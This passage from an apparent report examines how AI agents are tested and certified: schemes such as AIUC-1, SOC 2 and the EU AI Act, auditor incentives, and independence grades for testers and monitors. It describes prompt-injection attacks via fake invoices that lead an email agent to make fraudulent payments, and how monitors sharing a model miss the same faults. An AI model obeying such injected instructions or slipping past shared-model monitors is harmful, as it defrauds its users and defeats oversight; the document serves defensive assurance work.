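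In November 2026 FIOR announced that the security company NCC Group had assessed its gateway. The assessment followed Principles Based Assurance, a method from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), according to Biometric Update's *FIOR AI agent gateway receives UK cyber resilience assessment*. The assessor works through a set of claims about how the company designs, builds, distributes and maintains the product, rather than a fixed checklist, and grades each claim as met, unmet, in doubt or resting on an assumption. Becrypt, whose operating system went through the same scheme, says the claims reflect the particular product and how customers will use it.

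NCC Group examined 72 claims and found none unmet, but one was in doubt because FIOR had not shown that people with disabilities could install and use the product securely. FIOR's chief executive said the process took less than six months, compared with the four to eight weeks that Schellman gives for AIUC-1.

The assessment covers whether the gateway can protect itself from attack. This is useful because an attacker who took over the gateway could approve anything. However, it doesn't establish that the gateway stops every harmful action by an agent, which is what a customer buys it for.

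Accounts differ on how much the method involves attacking the product. *We Became One of Only Four NCSC-Certified Cyber Resilience Test Facilities*, by Infinum, which does such assessments, says that the method tests how well a product resists attacks through its public interfaces. Biometric Update says that assessors review evidence from the vendor. Assessors may test some claims and review evidence for others, and a buyer can check in the report which claims they tested themselves.

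FIOR published the report, which let Biometric Update notice a discrepancy that a badge alone would have hidden. The company says that no information leaves the customer's premises, but the report records connections from the gateway to a server that FIOR hosts and doesn't specify what is sent over them. The product may carry the label "Cyber Resilience Assessed", but the assessment is not a certification, the NCSC did not conduct it, and it applies only to version 26.2 of the gateway.

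### Public programmes in Singapore and Britain

Singapore has approached the problem by having outsiders test real applications and publishing what they learned. In the Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit body that IMDA set up, paired 17 organisations that used generative AI with 16 specialist testing companies. Each pair decided which risks mattered for its application and how to measure them. The organisers' report drew four main lessons, and all of them apply to the email agent:

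- **Test the risks that matter in context.** General safety scores would not reveal whether the agent pays the wrong supplier, so somebody who knows how the firm handles invoices has to help design the test.
- **Don't expect suitable test data to exist.** The tester would probably have to write realistic invoices, including awkward ones that are perfectly genuine.
- **Look inside the application.** Checking the steps between the request and the final reply can show where a failure began, such as in a search of the client files or a call to the payment tool.
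- **Use language models as judges with care.** They make it possible to score thousands of replies, but people need to check them against their own judgements.

The pilot produced no certificates and no common pass mark. It ran different tests on seventeen applications, so its results can't show how safe such products are in general. They are better evidence about testing itself, and suggest that much of the cost lies in deciding what to test, which an automated tool does not do for a vendor.

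IMDA also drafted a starter kit for testing applications built on language models. The 2025 draft covered the risks of false statements, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to hostile prompts. A vendor can run many of the tests with Project Moonshot, a free tool from the AI Verify Foundation. A company with one engineer can use them to find basic faults cheaply before paying an outside tester. However, the results are still first-party evidence, and a kit for applications in general may not cover everything an agent can do with its tools.

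The British government has concentrated on the quality of assurance providers. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) considered three ways to improve it: certifying individual professionals, certifying the processes they use, and accrediting the companies they work for. It favoured starting with the professionals, because AI assurance standards were too immature to support much else. It also promised an expert group to work on a code of ethics and a skills framework, and £11 million for new assurance methods.

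Small buyers cannot rely on any of this yet. Certifying professionals could eventually help the accounting firm tell a competent tester from a bad one, but it would not show that any particular test was done well. The government website now marks the roadmap as a publication of the "2024 to 2026 Starmer Labour government", so its plans do not necessarily bind later ministers.

### What the law requires

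The EU AI Act does not require independent evaluation of most high-risk systems, although vendors and testers sometimes suggest that the law already demands independent testing. In a March 2026 announcement, SecureIQLab claimed that the Act would require organisations to demonstrate independent evaluation of their high-risk systems from 2 August that year, a date that has since moved.

The Act requires a "conformity assessment" before a provider puts a high-risk AI system on the market. For most uses listed as high-risk, including recruitment, credit scoring and education, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management and technical documents against the Act's requirements, signs a declaration of conformity and adds the CE mark. The requirements include resilience against outsiders who try to alter how the system behaves, so a provider can't properly ignore prompt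 injection, but it doesn't have to hire anyone to test for it.

An outside body, called a notified body, has a role in two main cases. The first is biometric systems, such as those that identify people by their faces. Their providers can avoid an outside assessment only if they fully apply official European standards or specifications. The second is AI in products that already need an outside check under other laws, such as many medical devices. The AI is then assessed as part of that check.

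The email agent probably falls outside the high-risk category, because sorting mail and paying invoices are not on the list. The recruiter's CV-scoring system in David C's example would almost certainly fall inside it, so two small vendors with nearly identical technology could have very different duties. Even the recruiter's vendor would normally do its own assessment, so the CE mark on its product would be its own declaration, not a third party's certificate.

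The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, had entered into force that month and postponed these duties. The rules for the listed uses now apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Until then, a vendor who calls its agent "EU AI Act certified" is either describing a voluntary review or misleading its customers.

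The Act separately requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test them adversarially and report serious incidents. It presumes a model poses this risk if training used more than 10^25 computing operations. A voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act also calls for independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. These rules apply only to the largest developers. The email agent's vendor may benefit from them if it uses such a model, but they don't require anyone to examine the agent itself.

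The California bill SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI models and applications. Certified developers would have gained a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. Because the bill covered applications as well as models, ordinary vendors could have applied, and the legal defence would have given them a reason to do so beyond impressing customers. But lenient certification could have protected careless vendors in court, so much would have depended on how strictly the state supervised the certifiers.

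AB 1405, from the same year, would make auditors enrol with a state agency before carrying out AI audits that California law requires, and would let the public report misconduct by enrolled auditors. Such a register would help a buyer check that an auditor exists and whether it has a bad record, but it would not require anyone to have an agent audited.

### Levels of assurance, and why a model's results don't carry over

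If a large developer did let outside auditors in, readers of the audit would need to know how far the auditors had relied on the developer's own statements. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this. The levels apply to audits of developers whose models are at most about a year behind the most capable ones.

At AAL-1, which the paper describes as the peak of current practice, auditors depend a good deal on what the company tells them and draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, they see more non-public information, take fewer of the company's statements on trust and look at risks across the whole organisation. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers in this group and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-3 and AAL-4 demand still more, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out any significant deception by the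 company. According to the paper, nobody can yet carry out audits at those two levels.

The scale grades confidence in an audit's conclusion, not how favourable the conclusion is. An AAL-2 audit that found serious faults would be more trustworthy than an AAL-1 audit that found none, although a vendor's website could easily present the level as a quality score. Two of the paper's many authors work for AIUC, which would benefit from wider use of private auditing. It would still be valuable for auditors to state how much they took on trust, and an AIUC-1 auditor could do so for an agent.

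The paper also warns against "abstraction errors", which means drawing a conclusion about the whole after examining only one component. Buyers of agents are especially likely to make this mistake because the model developer is usually the best-known company involved and publishes the most.

Suppose an excellent audit finds that a model obeys one in 200 injected instructions, and three vendors build email agents on it. The first agent can only draft replies, so an injection produces a bad draft that a person may catch. The second can pay invoices and has standing instructions to trust any email that appears to come from the customer's own domain. An attacker who forges such an address may succeed far more often than one time in 200. The third can also pay invoices, but a person must approve every payment to a new account, so most successful injections cost the customer nothing.

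An agent's risk can therefore be higher or lower than the figure for the model. Anthropic's browser tests of Opus 5, with and without safeguards, showed the same effect. An audit of the model developer can still help the accounting firm with questions that the vendor can't answer, such as whether someone could have tampered with the model. To assess the risk of fraudulent payments, the firm needs a test of the agent with its tools and settings in place.

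### Carnegie Mellon's assurance prototype

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University have tried to design a process that covers both a finished system and the way people built it. Kim and colleagues began with the weaknesses of existing methods and drew up five requirements. An assurance process should examine outcomes as well as procedures, cover every stage of a system's life and everyone involved, give the assessor clear instructions, end in concrete recommendations, and have evidence that it works. Their prototype has four parts:

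1. A **responsibility matrix** sets out who should do what at each stage, from the first decision to build the system to its monitoring in use.
2. An **interview protocol** has questions for each of those people, to find out whether they did it.
3. A **maturity matrix** describes good practice at each stage, and the assessor uses it to rate both the process and its results.
4. A **report template**, which borrows from business accounting, presents the findings and recommends improvements.

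For the email agent, the assessor would interview the vendor's founder and engineer and a partner at the accounting firm. The partner might reveal that the firm never set a payment limit because everyone thought the vendor had done so. A red team attacking a copy of the agent in a sandbox would probably miss this, as would an auditor who saw only the vendor's records. But interviews would not uncover a new injection that nobody at either company had thought of. The prototype uses data, models and test results to assess outcomes, so its security findings would depend heavily on whether someone had attacked the agent well.

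The researchers tried the prototype on two real systems: a tool that tags business documents at a large private company, and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They also interviewed six experts with practical experience in AI assurance, auditing or governance. The researchers report that the process worked in both organisations and found problems specific to each system. The trials also showed that assessors need some flexibility and that the timing of an assessment matters.

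This evidence is encouraging but thin. The people who designed the prototype also applied it, so the trials can't show that another assessor would reach the same verdict. The six experts gave opinions of the method, which the researchers call a shallower perspective than the trials. The study also didn't try to show that better procedures cause better outcomes. ISO/IEC 42001 and SOC 2 depend on the same assumption, which is reasonable but still needs testing for agents. The two systems also differ a good deal from one that reads strangers' mail and can move money.

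Kim and colleagues have put their materials online and say companies can use them to assess themselves. A small vendor could use the interview questions to prepare for a paid audit, but its answers alone would convince few customers.

### The schemes compared

The table shows what each scheme examines and what a customer can expect to see. AIUC-1 is the only established certificate listed that always involves testing the agent itself with attacks.

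| Scheme | Object examined | Is the agent attacked? | Who tests or assesses | How often | What the reader receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIUC-1 | One agent, as the vendor defines it | Yes | AIUC runs the attacks; an auditor reviews the evidence | Tests every quarter, audit every year | Certificate; test results if the vendor shares them |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How an organisation manages AI | No | Certification body | Every year, with full renewal after three | Certificate; statement of applicability on request |
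| SOC 2 | Controls at a service company | Not required | Outside auditor | Usually every year | Detailed report, usually in confidence |
| AI Controls Matrix | Controls at a company that builds AI applications | "Where applicable" | Independent assessor | At least every year | Depends on the assessor and vendor |
| SecureIQLab's AI firewall test | A security product | No; testers attack sample applications behind the firewall | SecureIQLab | One round planned for 2026 | Comparative and individual reports, once published |
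| NCSC method, as used for FIOR | One version of a connected product | No; the focus is the product's own resilience | Approved test facility | Again for each later version | Report and label, but no certificate |
| Singapore's pilot | An application in its setting | Depends on the risks chosen | Specialist testing company | Once | Published lessons |
| EU AI Act, most listed high-risk uses | A high-risk AI system | No outside attack required | The provider itself | Before sale and after substantial changes | Declaration of conformity and CE mark |
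| AI Assurance Levels (proposal) | A large developer and its systems | Not the main purpose | Outside auditors | Periodically and after major changes | Audit summary with a stated level |
| Carnegie Mellon prototype | An AI system and how people built and run it | Not by the process itself | Outside assurance professional | At several stages of the system's life | Report with ratings and recommendations |

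## Who pays the tester and how independent it is

The company being tested usually chooses and pays the tester. A vendor that wants a SOC 2 report hires the audit firm, and a vendor that wants an AIUC-1 certificate chooses among AIUC-accredited auditors. Customers have no part in either decision. An auditor who finds many faults may lose the client to one who finds fewer, and the accounting firm that bought the email agent would never learn that a stricter auditor was available.

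Auditors also have reasons to be honest, such as their reputation and professional rules. The best measurements of whether these outweigh the incentives to be dishonest come from other industries, where researchers could check auditors' findings against the facts.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who visits three times a year, measures emissions and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on this system with the regulator, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). The existing rules looked strict. Audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone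 who filed false reports.

Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper one at a typical textile factory cost about 40,000. Some auditors were therefore probably not taking all the measurements.

The researchers randomly chose 233 of 473 factories for a new system with four parts:

- **Assignment.** The researchers assigned an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
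- **Payment.** The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
- **Back-checks.** Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

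The other 240 factories kept the old system. Late in the second year, the colleges back-checked some of these too, without telling the auditors that they might.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93% of the factories met the limit for dust from their boilers, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. Auditors reported 73% of their dust readings as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while only 19% of the back-check readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

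The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. This improvement did not come merely from recruiting better auditors, because audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution under the new one. In response, the factories cut their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly because the dirtiest ones cleaned up.

By a rough estimate, auditors concealed about two-thirds of violations under the old system. They reported violations in about 16% of readings, while back-checks found them in 44%. Under the new system, auditors reported about 86% as many violations as the back-checks found.

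Duflo and colleagues introduced the four parts together, so they can't tell how much each contributed. The package also didn't end false reporting, since auditors in the new system still reported 39% of their dust readings as just under the limit, while 14% of the back-check readings fell in that range.

An agent's auditor would be under the same kind of pressure but could give in to it less visibly. Gujarat's auditors had to make up a number to pass a factory that was over the legal limit. AIUC-1 sets no maximum attack success rate, so a lenient auditor could accept thin evidence without writing anything false. Vendors may also respond less to a bad audit than the factories did, because they mostly risk losing customers who hear about it, whereas Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity.

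### Websites with a privacy seal

A certificate can mislead even if nobody falsifies anything, because the companies that most want one may be those with the most to hide. Economists call this adverse selection. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, looked for it among websites with a seal from TRUSTe, then the best-known certifier of online privacy.

Edelman judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software visited them automatically. The software gave each web form its own email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed each download on a separate virtual computer to look for spyware. By these tests, 50 of 924 popular sites with the seal were untrustworthy (5.4%), compared with 13,148 of 528,457 sites without it (2.5%). Sites with the seal were still less trustworthy when he accounted for popularity, and when he compared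 only sites with forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail.

A seal gives visitors a reason to trust a site more only if trustworthy sites get it more often than untrustworthy ones do. TRUSTe relied mainly on what applicants said about themselves, so an untrustworthy site could easily get its seal. TRUSTe earned up to $7,999 a year from each site it certified and nothing from those it refused. In ten years it had revoked two certificates. It had also received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and concluded that none required a member to change anything.

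The share of certified sites that were untrustworthy rose from none of 28 in January 1998 to 1.8% of 1,467 in January 2000 and 3.4% of 1,554 in January 2006. These counts include less popular members. Edelman judged the earlier members by their later behaviour, so the early figures are approximate. But the rise is plausible, because reputable companies gave the seal a good reputation, which then gave less reputable ones a reason to buy it.

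TRUSTe replied that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. It said that two of the four sites Edelman had singled out were no longer in its programme and that it had listed a third by mistake. It also conceded that an accreditation programme will err on the side of rating companies as trustworthy. Edelman disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board. TRUSTe's first point is partly valid, because a site can send a lot of junk mail without breaking its own privacy policy. But visitors probably took the seal as a general sign of good conduct, just as the accounting firm might take a certificate for an email agent as a sign that its payments are safe.

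A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, did better. Only three of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy, compared with the seven expected among as many uncertified sites. Its strictness may have made its seal more informative, but the difference could be luck. BBBOnLine examined applicants in more detail, built up a backlog and had issued only 631 certificates before it closed the programme to newcomers.

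The first companies to get AIUC-1 certification are mostly established technology companies, as the first to get TRUSTe's seal probably were. Even if the AIUC-1 companies have few breaches, customers will still know little about the vendors that join once the badge is well known.

### "Fast and easy" SOC 2 reports

SOC 2 is a more recent case that small vendors are likely to encounter. In February 2026, Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* described dozens of software companies that help vendors prepare for a SOC 2 examination. Some promise a result within weeks, or even hours. Most are not accounting firms and can't sign the auditor's opinion, so some refer customers to a network of audit firms, often small ones. An audit firm that gets its work this way has to please the software company as well as the client.

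Sean Linton, who chairs the AICPA's SOC 2 working group, said that speed might be reducing quality and objectivity. Terry O'Brien of Schellman, a member of the same group, said that some reports were plainly templates, with any five identical except for the client's logo. Both work for firms that compete with the cheap providers, so they have an interest in saying this. The makers of the software argue that it makes SOC 2 more accessible and efficient. This is partly true, because their tools can pull evidence directly from a client's systems, which saves a small vendor from collecting dozens of screenshots.

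Anyone with several reports from the same audit firm can test O'Brien's claim, and the AICPA has told its peer reviewers, accountants who inspect other firms' work, to do so. According to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026), a reviewer who finds warning signs, such as implausibly short timelines, may compare about five of the firm's SOC 2 engagements. If the risk assessments, sample sizes and tests are all identical, the engagements don't meet professional standards. The firm may then have to change its quality controls or let an outsider review its finished work.

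A peer review is weaker than Gujarat's back-checks because the reviewer reads the auditor's files but does not repeat the tests. It is still useful to small buyers. The accounting firm will see only one report on its vendor and have no others to compare it with, but it can ask for the audit firm's latest peer review result.

A vendor that buys a cheap report in good faith also takes a risk. KPMG's *Beyond checkbox* (2026) points out that if an auditor breaks the independence rules, the report loses its credibility and the audited company suffers. A small vendor might then have to pay for a second examination. The warning is reasonable, although KPMG sells audits itself.

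The most serious accusations concern Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reported in March that an anonymous whistleblower had accused Delve of fabricating evidence for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, a standard for managing information security. The whistleblower also accused it of sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper examination. Delve rejected the accusations. According to AIChief's *Delve under fire for fake compliance customer deception*, it said customers could choose their own auditor or one from its network of independent, accredited firms, which other platforms also used. It said it supplied draft templates, as its competitors do, and that these "are not the same as ‘pre-filled evidence’".

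Delve draws a real distinction between templates and fabricated evidence. A small vendor could properly adapt a template that describes how a company removes departing employees' access. A record of a removal that nobody carried out would be a fabrication. An auditor who compared the record with the login system would notice the fabrication, but one who read only the documents on the platform might not.

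### AIUC's several roles

The AIUC-1 scheme also lets vendors choose a lenient auditor. AIUC itself writes the standard, runs the attacks, issues the certificates and sells insurance that the certificates make possible. In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, Zeltser calls these combined roles the most consequential question about the scheme and cites Zack Korman's argument that they create conflicts of interest at every step.

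These conflicts of interest could weaken the testing. A harder test might delay a sale, and refusing a certificate could cost AIUC both the certification fee and an insurance customer. AIUC also accredits the auditors, so an auditor who thought its tests were weak might hesitate to say so. Zeltser compares the arrangement to the credit rating agencies, whose fees came from the companies they rated. That payment model contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

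AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. If this is right, AIUC differs from a rating agency, which does not have to compensate investors merely because a bond it rated has failed. The strength of the reply depends on the terms of the insurance, which Zeltser's article does not give.

If few certified vendors buy insurance from AIUC, it earns most of its money from certification and loses little when an agent fails.

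Companies that sell insurance often pass much of the risk to other insurers, and some only arrange policies that another company backs. A start-up also can't lose more than it owns. One new attack could hit many certified agents at once, and the total claims might exceed AIUC's capital.

If the policy doesn't cover payments to fraudsters, AIUC loses nothing from the failure the accounting firm fears most. If it covers only the vendor's legal liability, AIUC may also pay nothing when the vendor's contract with the firm rules out claims against the vendor.

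A hypothetical example shows how much these terms can change AIUC's incentive. Suppose a weak agent has an extra 5% chance each year of causing a $200,000 claim. If the vendor is insured and AIUC bears the whole loss, certifying that agent costs AIUC an expected $10,000 a year. If only three in ten certified vendors buy cover and AIUC bears a tenth of each loss, the expected cost falls to $300 a year. AIUC would then have little financial reason to turn away a $20,000 certification fee.

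An insurer can also charge more for a weak agent and insure it anyway. AIUC therefore has a good reason to find out how weak each agent is, but less reason to refuse the certificate or tell customers what it found. The founders' reply supports the claim that AIUC tests carefully more than the claim that its pass mark is high. AIUC could strengthen the reply by publishing the proportion of certified agents it insures, its share of each loss and the exclusions.

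### Three grades of independence

An auditor with no financial conflict can still depend on the vendor in other ways, such as by using the same language model as the agent or relying on records that the vendor could have changed. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes grading independence from 0 to 3 on each of three questions.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What does the auditor share with the agent? | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed? |
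|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, instructions, filters, tools and hosting | The agent itself |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Some tools, filters or hosting, with a different version of the model | The operator or provider that keeps the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the vendor pays | At most a cloud service | A provider that invents records before anyone signs them |
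| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access | No language model or other trained component | Only someone who breaks into the secure hardware that produces the records |

The overall grade is the lowest of the three scores, because someone who wants an undeserved pass needs to exploit only one weakness. An auditor appointed by a regulator would score 3 for control, but its overall grade would be 0 if it ran the agent's own model and relied on the agent's account of its actions.

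AIUC's test of the email agent would probably score 2 for control, since AIUC is a separate organisation that the vendor pays. If AIUC did not disclose which models its attack and judging tools run on, the second grade could be at most 1, because Ghanem and Al-Bander don't treat unknown components as independent. Ordinary logs would score 1 for evidence. The overall grade would then be at most 1, even if everyone involved were honest.

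A vendor and its tester can raise some of these grades fairly cheaply. For instance, a short program that checks account numbers doesn't share a language model with the agent. The program should read records directly from the payment service, because a fault in the agent's connector could mislead both the program and the agent. An outside party can also hold signed copies of the logs, so that nobody can rewrite them later without being detected.

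A signature can't show that a record is complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that graded its own records of public web pages and had to exclude 82 addresses because its software might have read only part of each page. A signature on such a record would be valid, but a reader could still assume the record covered the whole page. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each record to state what it covers and what it leaves out.

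The weakest-link rule also discards information. In Ghanem and Al-Bander's own calculations, arrangements with an overall grade of 1 caught from none to 51.6% of the faults they were worst at finding. But averaging the grades overstated an arrangement's worst-case performance in 92% of the 64 possible combinations, compared with 27% for using the lowest grade. The researchers recommend publishing all three grades, so that a vendor would know which one to improve.

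### When the agent and the tester miss the same fault

The second grade matters because an agent and its tester can overlook a fault for the same reason (a common-cause miss). For example, if the email agent fails to recognise a fake invoice and the tester judges the agent's behaviour with a language model from the same family, the invoice's wording may well cause that model to make the same mistake.

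Ghanem and Al-Bander model this with a method that reliability engineers use for backup systems. Let γ be the probability that some shared component makes both miss a fault. If that doesn't happen, each misses it independently with probability q. The probability that both miss it is then

γ + (1 − γ)q².

With γ = 0.10 and q = 0.10, the probability that the agent and the tester both miss a fault is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 0.109. Each alone misses a fault with probability 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19. If their misses were independent, both would miss a fault with probability 0.19², or about 0.036. The shared component makes a joint miss three times as likely. The tester catches 43% of the faults that the agent misses, while an equally good but independent tester would catch 81%.

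The same result follows from the correlation between their misses, ρ. If the agent misses a fault with probability p₁ and the tester with probability p₂, both miss it with probability

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

In this example ρ is about 0.47, which again gives 0.109.

Adding testers that share the same component hardly helps. If two are added, the probability that a fault escapes every tester is 0.1009, and adding more cannot lower it below 0.10. Adding one independent tester of the same quality instead lowers it to 0.036. A vendor that pays for three automated tools should therefore ask whether all three run on the same model.

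Choosing a different model developer helps, but probably not enough. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine language-model judges from seven model families were equivalent to only about two independent ones. That implies an average correlation of about 0.44 between pairs of judges. Those judges were scoring text, so the figure may not apply to auditing agents.

Testers with nothing in common may also miss the same faults, because some faults are hard to find. In the 1980s, programmers working separately wrote 27 versions of one program, and the versions failed together far more often than chance would predict. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore concede that their model may overstate how much shared components matter. Data on pairs of testers can't settle the question, because a model with a fixed minimum joint miss rate and a model with no minimum can fit the same data. Researchers would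 need to compare panels of at least three testers.

An internal audit team might use a second agent from the same model family to recheck the first agent's work from the provider's logs. In the paper's model, this arrangement finds and reports 5.9% of the missed faults that leave a trace in those logs. The researchers assumed that 90% of the second agent's misses would be common-cause, which gives it a 9.9% chance of catching a fault, and that the team would report 60% of what the agent caught. Multiplying 9.9% by 60% gives the 5.9%. Other plausible assumptions give results from 2.0% to 15.7%. Nobody measured any of this on a real agent, and the calculation leaves out whatever the human auditors might find themselves.

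The model also suggests that changing the tester's technology matters more than changing who employs the tester. An outside firm that used the agent's own model family caught 8.9% of the faults it was worst at finding, while an in-house team with unrelated technology and tamper-evident records caught 51.6%. The model assumes an outside firm paid by the vendor reports 90% of what it finds, but in Gujarat, auditors paid by the factories reported about a third as many violations as the back-checks found.

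With the paper's own values, an outside firm with the best technology catches 77% of the faults it is worst at finding, or 86% if a third party appoints and pays it. With the Gujarat rates, these figures fall to about 30% and 74%, which changes the conclusion. The comparison is rough because the Gujarat rates come from factories, not AI agents, but it suggests that the paper underrates the effect of who pays the tester.

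### Remedies

The researchers who studied these problems also tested or proposed remedies. Only the first three in the table have experimental support, and Duflo and colleagues tested them together.

| Remedy | What it changes | Evidence | Main difficulty for agent tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | The vendor can't pick a lenient auditor | Part of the Gujarat package | Some organisation needs the authority to assign auditors |
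| Pooled payment | The auditor's fee doesn't depend on pleasing the vendor | Part of the Gujarat package | Someone must collect the money and set a fee that covers honest work |
| Back-checks | A false result may come to light | Part of the Gujarat package | Repeating an easy test gives the same easy pass |
| Liability | The certifier pays for careless certificates | Edelman's proposal | Certifiers disclaim liability, and accepting it would raise their costs |
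| Published failures | Customers can see complaints, refusals and withdrawals | Edelman's proposal covers complaints | Publicity may discourage applicants |

Duflo and colleagues argue that assignment, pooled payment and back-checks depend on one another. If factories choose the auditor, auditors still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with back-checks. If nobody checks the results, a factory can secretly pay an assigned auditor. An assigned auditor whose fee is too low will still skip the measurements. The pool paid auditors nearly twice what factories had been paying, so the reform also required more money.

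AIUC could introduce part of this system without waiting for a regulator. It has several accredited auditors and could assign them to vendors at random for a fixed fee. That would stop vendors from choosing a lenient auditor, but it would not affect AIUC's own tests, which matter more for prompt injection and which no one else in the scheme runs. Someone AIUC doesn't control needs to back-check those tests.

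In Gujarat, the auditor and the college both measured the same chimney, but anyone back-checking an agent should write some new attacks. Repeating AIUC's attacks could reveal a false result, but not that the attacks were too easy. Suppose AIUC reports no successes in 300 attempts, and a back-check with 60 new attacks succeeds six times. If the agent's true attack success rate were 1%, six or more successes would occur about once in 30,000 back-checks, so either the original attacks were weaker or somebody misreported the results. A clean back-check would be much weaker evidence, because zero successes in 60 attempts is compatible with a rate of up to 5%.

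Liability would give certifiers a financial reason to be careful without changing who pays them. Edelman suggests that a certifier that fails to take reasonable care could be liable for negligence. He notes that similar claims against rating agencies and financial auditors have had mixed results, and that TRUSTe told users in its terms not to rely on its certifications at all. A certifier with real liability would probably charge more and refuse more applicants. That would be an improvement for the accounting firm, though a small vendor with a good but unusual agent might find no one willing to risk certifying it.

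*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends further safeguards for audits of the largest developers. Auditors would disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that prevent companies from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before taking a job in the industry. An "auditor of auditors" could withdraw their accreditation. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways to reduce auditors' dependence on the companies they audit. Disclosure would be the easiest of these safeguards to apply to small vendors' agents, because it needs no new institution.

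Publishing failures would also be easy. Edelman proposes that regulators make certifiers publish the complaints they receive, or collect and count the complaints themselves, as the US Department of Transportation does for airlines. AIUC could publish how many agents it has tested, how many failed at first, how many it refused to certify and how many certificates it has suspended, without naming any vendor that never received one. But it would have to name any agent whose certificate it suspended.

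## What a certificate covers and how long it holds

Even a strict tester with no stake in the result examines one agent in one set-up for a few days or weeks. The customer then uses a somewhat different agent for a year or more. Several people can change the agent after the test, and the customer won't always notice.

| Part of the agent | How the email agent might change after the test | Who changes it | Would the accounting firm notice? |
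|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | A newer or cheaper model replaces the old one | Vendor | Probably not |
| Standing instructions | A new line tells the agent to handle invoices faster | Vendor | No |
| Tools | The agent gains a connection to the payment system | Vendor or firm | Yes, if the firm added it |
| Permissions | The agent may now open every client folder | Firm | Yes |
| Connected data and memory | The agent reads a second mailbox and keeps notes from old emails | Firm, the agent itself and anyone who writes to it | Partly |
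| Other agents | A supplier's ordering agent starts sending it messages | Firm or outsiders | Perhaps not |

### A payment tool that the test left out

Suppose the vendor certified its email agent with tools for reading, answering and filing mail. It also sells an optional payment connector, which it left out of the scope. The tester tried 2,000 hostile emails, and ten of them worked (these figures are invented). Some made the agent put a document in the wrong folder, and others made it add a line to a reply. The report records no fraudulent payments, but the tested agent had no payment connector.

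That record is accurate, but the agent had no means of paying anyone. *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026) reports a real example of such a zero. Injections succeeded in 14.8% of 108 runs in the ordinary set-up, and in none when the agent could call only about 2.4 tools, largely because, according to the paper, the tool the attacker needed was usually missing. The experiment covered one agent and six tasks, so the 14.8% means little, but no agent can carry out an attack that needs a tool it doesn't have.

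The accounting firm now switches on the payment connector. The next fake invoice contains the same hidden paragraph, and the model is about as likely to obey it as before. If it does, the firm could lose $8,000, whereas previously it would have had to move a document back to its folder. The certificate is still correct, but it does not cover this new risk. If the firm receives 48 such emails a year and the agent obeys 0.5% of them, it has a 21% chance of at least one fraudulent payment and an expected loss of $1,920 a year.

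Even the 0.5% is a guess for the new set-up, because the payment tool gives attackers a new goal and the tester tried no attacks aimed at it. Nobody has been dishonest, since the tester examined what the vendor submitted and the firm used the product as the vendor intended. The firm would have known about the gap if the scope statement had included the line "payment connector: not tested". If the statement lists only what the tester examined, the firm has to notice what is missing.

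### How much one changed part matters

In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the result depends on the scaffolding, which they call the "harness". They tested 14 combinations of a language model and one of three open-source agents, OpenClaw, Hermes and Nanobot. Each of their 128 cases paired an ordinary request with a hostile instruction in something the agent would read, and they ran every case three times with each combination.

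Attacks on the model GLM-5.2 succeeded 54.7% of the time in OpenClaw, 23.8% in Hermes and 12.6% in Nanobot. GLM-5.2 was the safest of four models in Nanobot, but in OpenClaw attacks on MiniMax M3 succeeded much less often (31.2%). A buyer therefore can't assume that a model's score in one product, or even its rough rank, will hold in another. A language model judged the results and agreed with automatic checks in 89.7% of a sample, so some of the figures are probably slightly wrong, but such errors are unlikely to explain the gap of 42 percentage points between OpenClaw and Nanobot.

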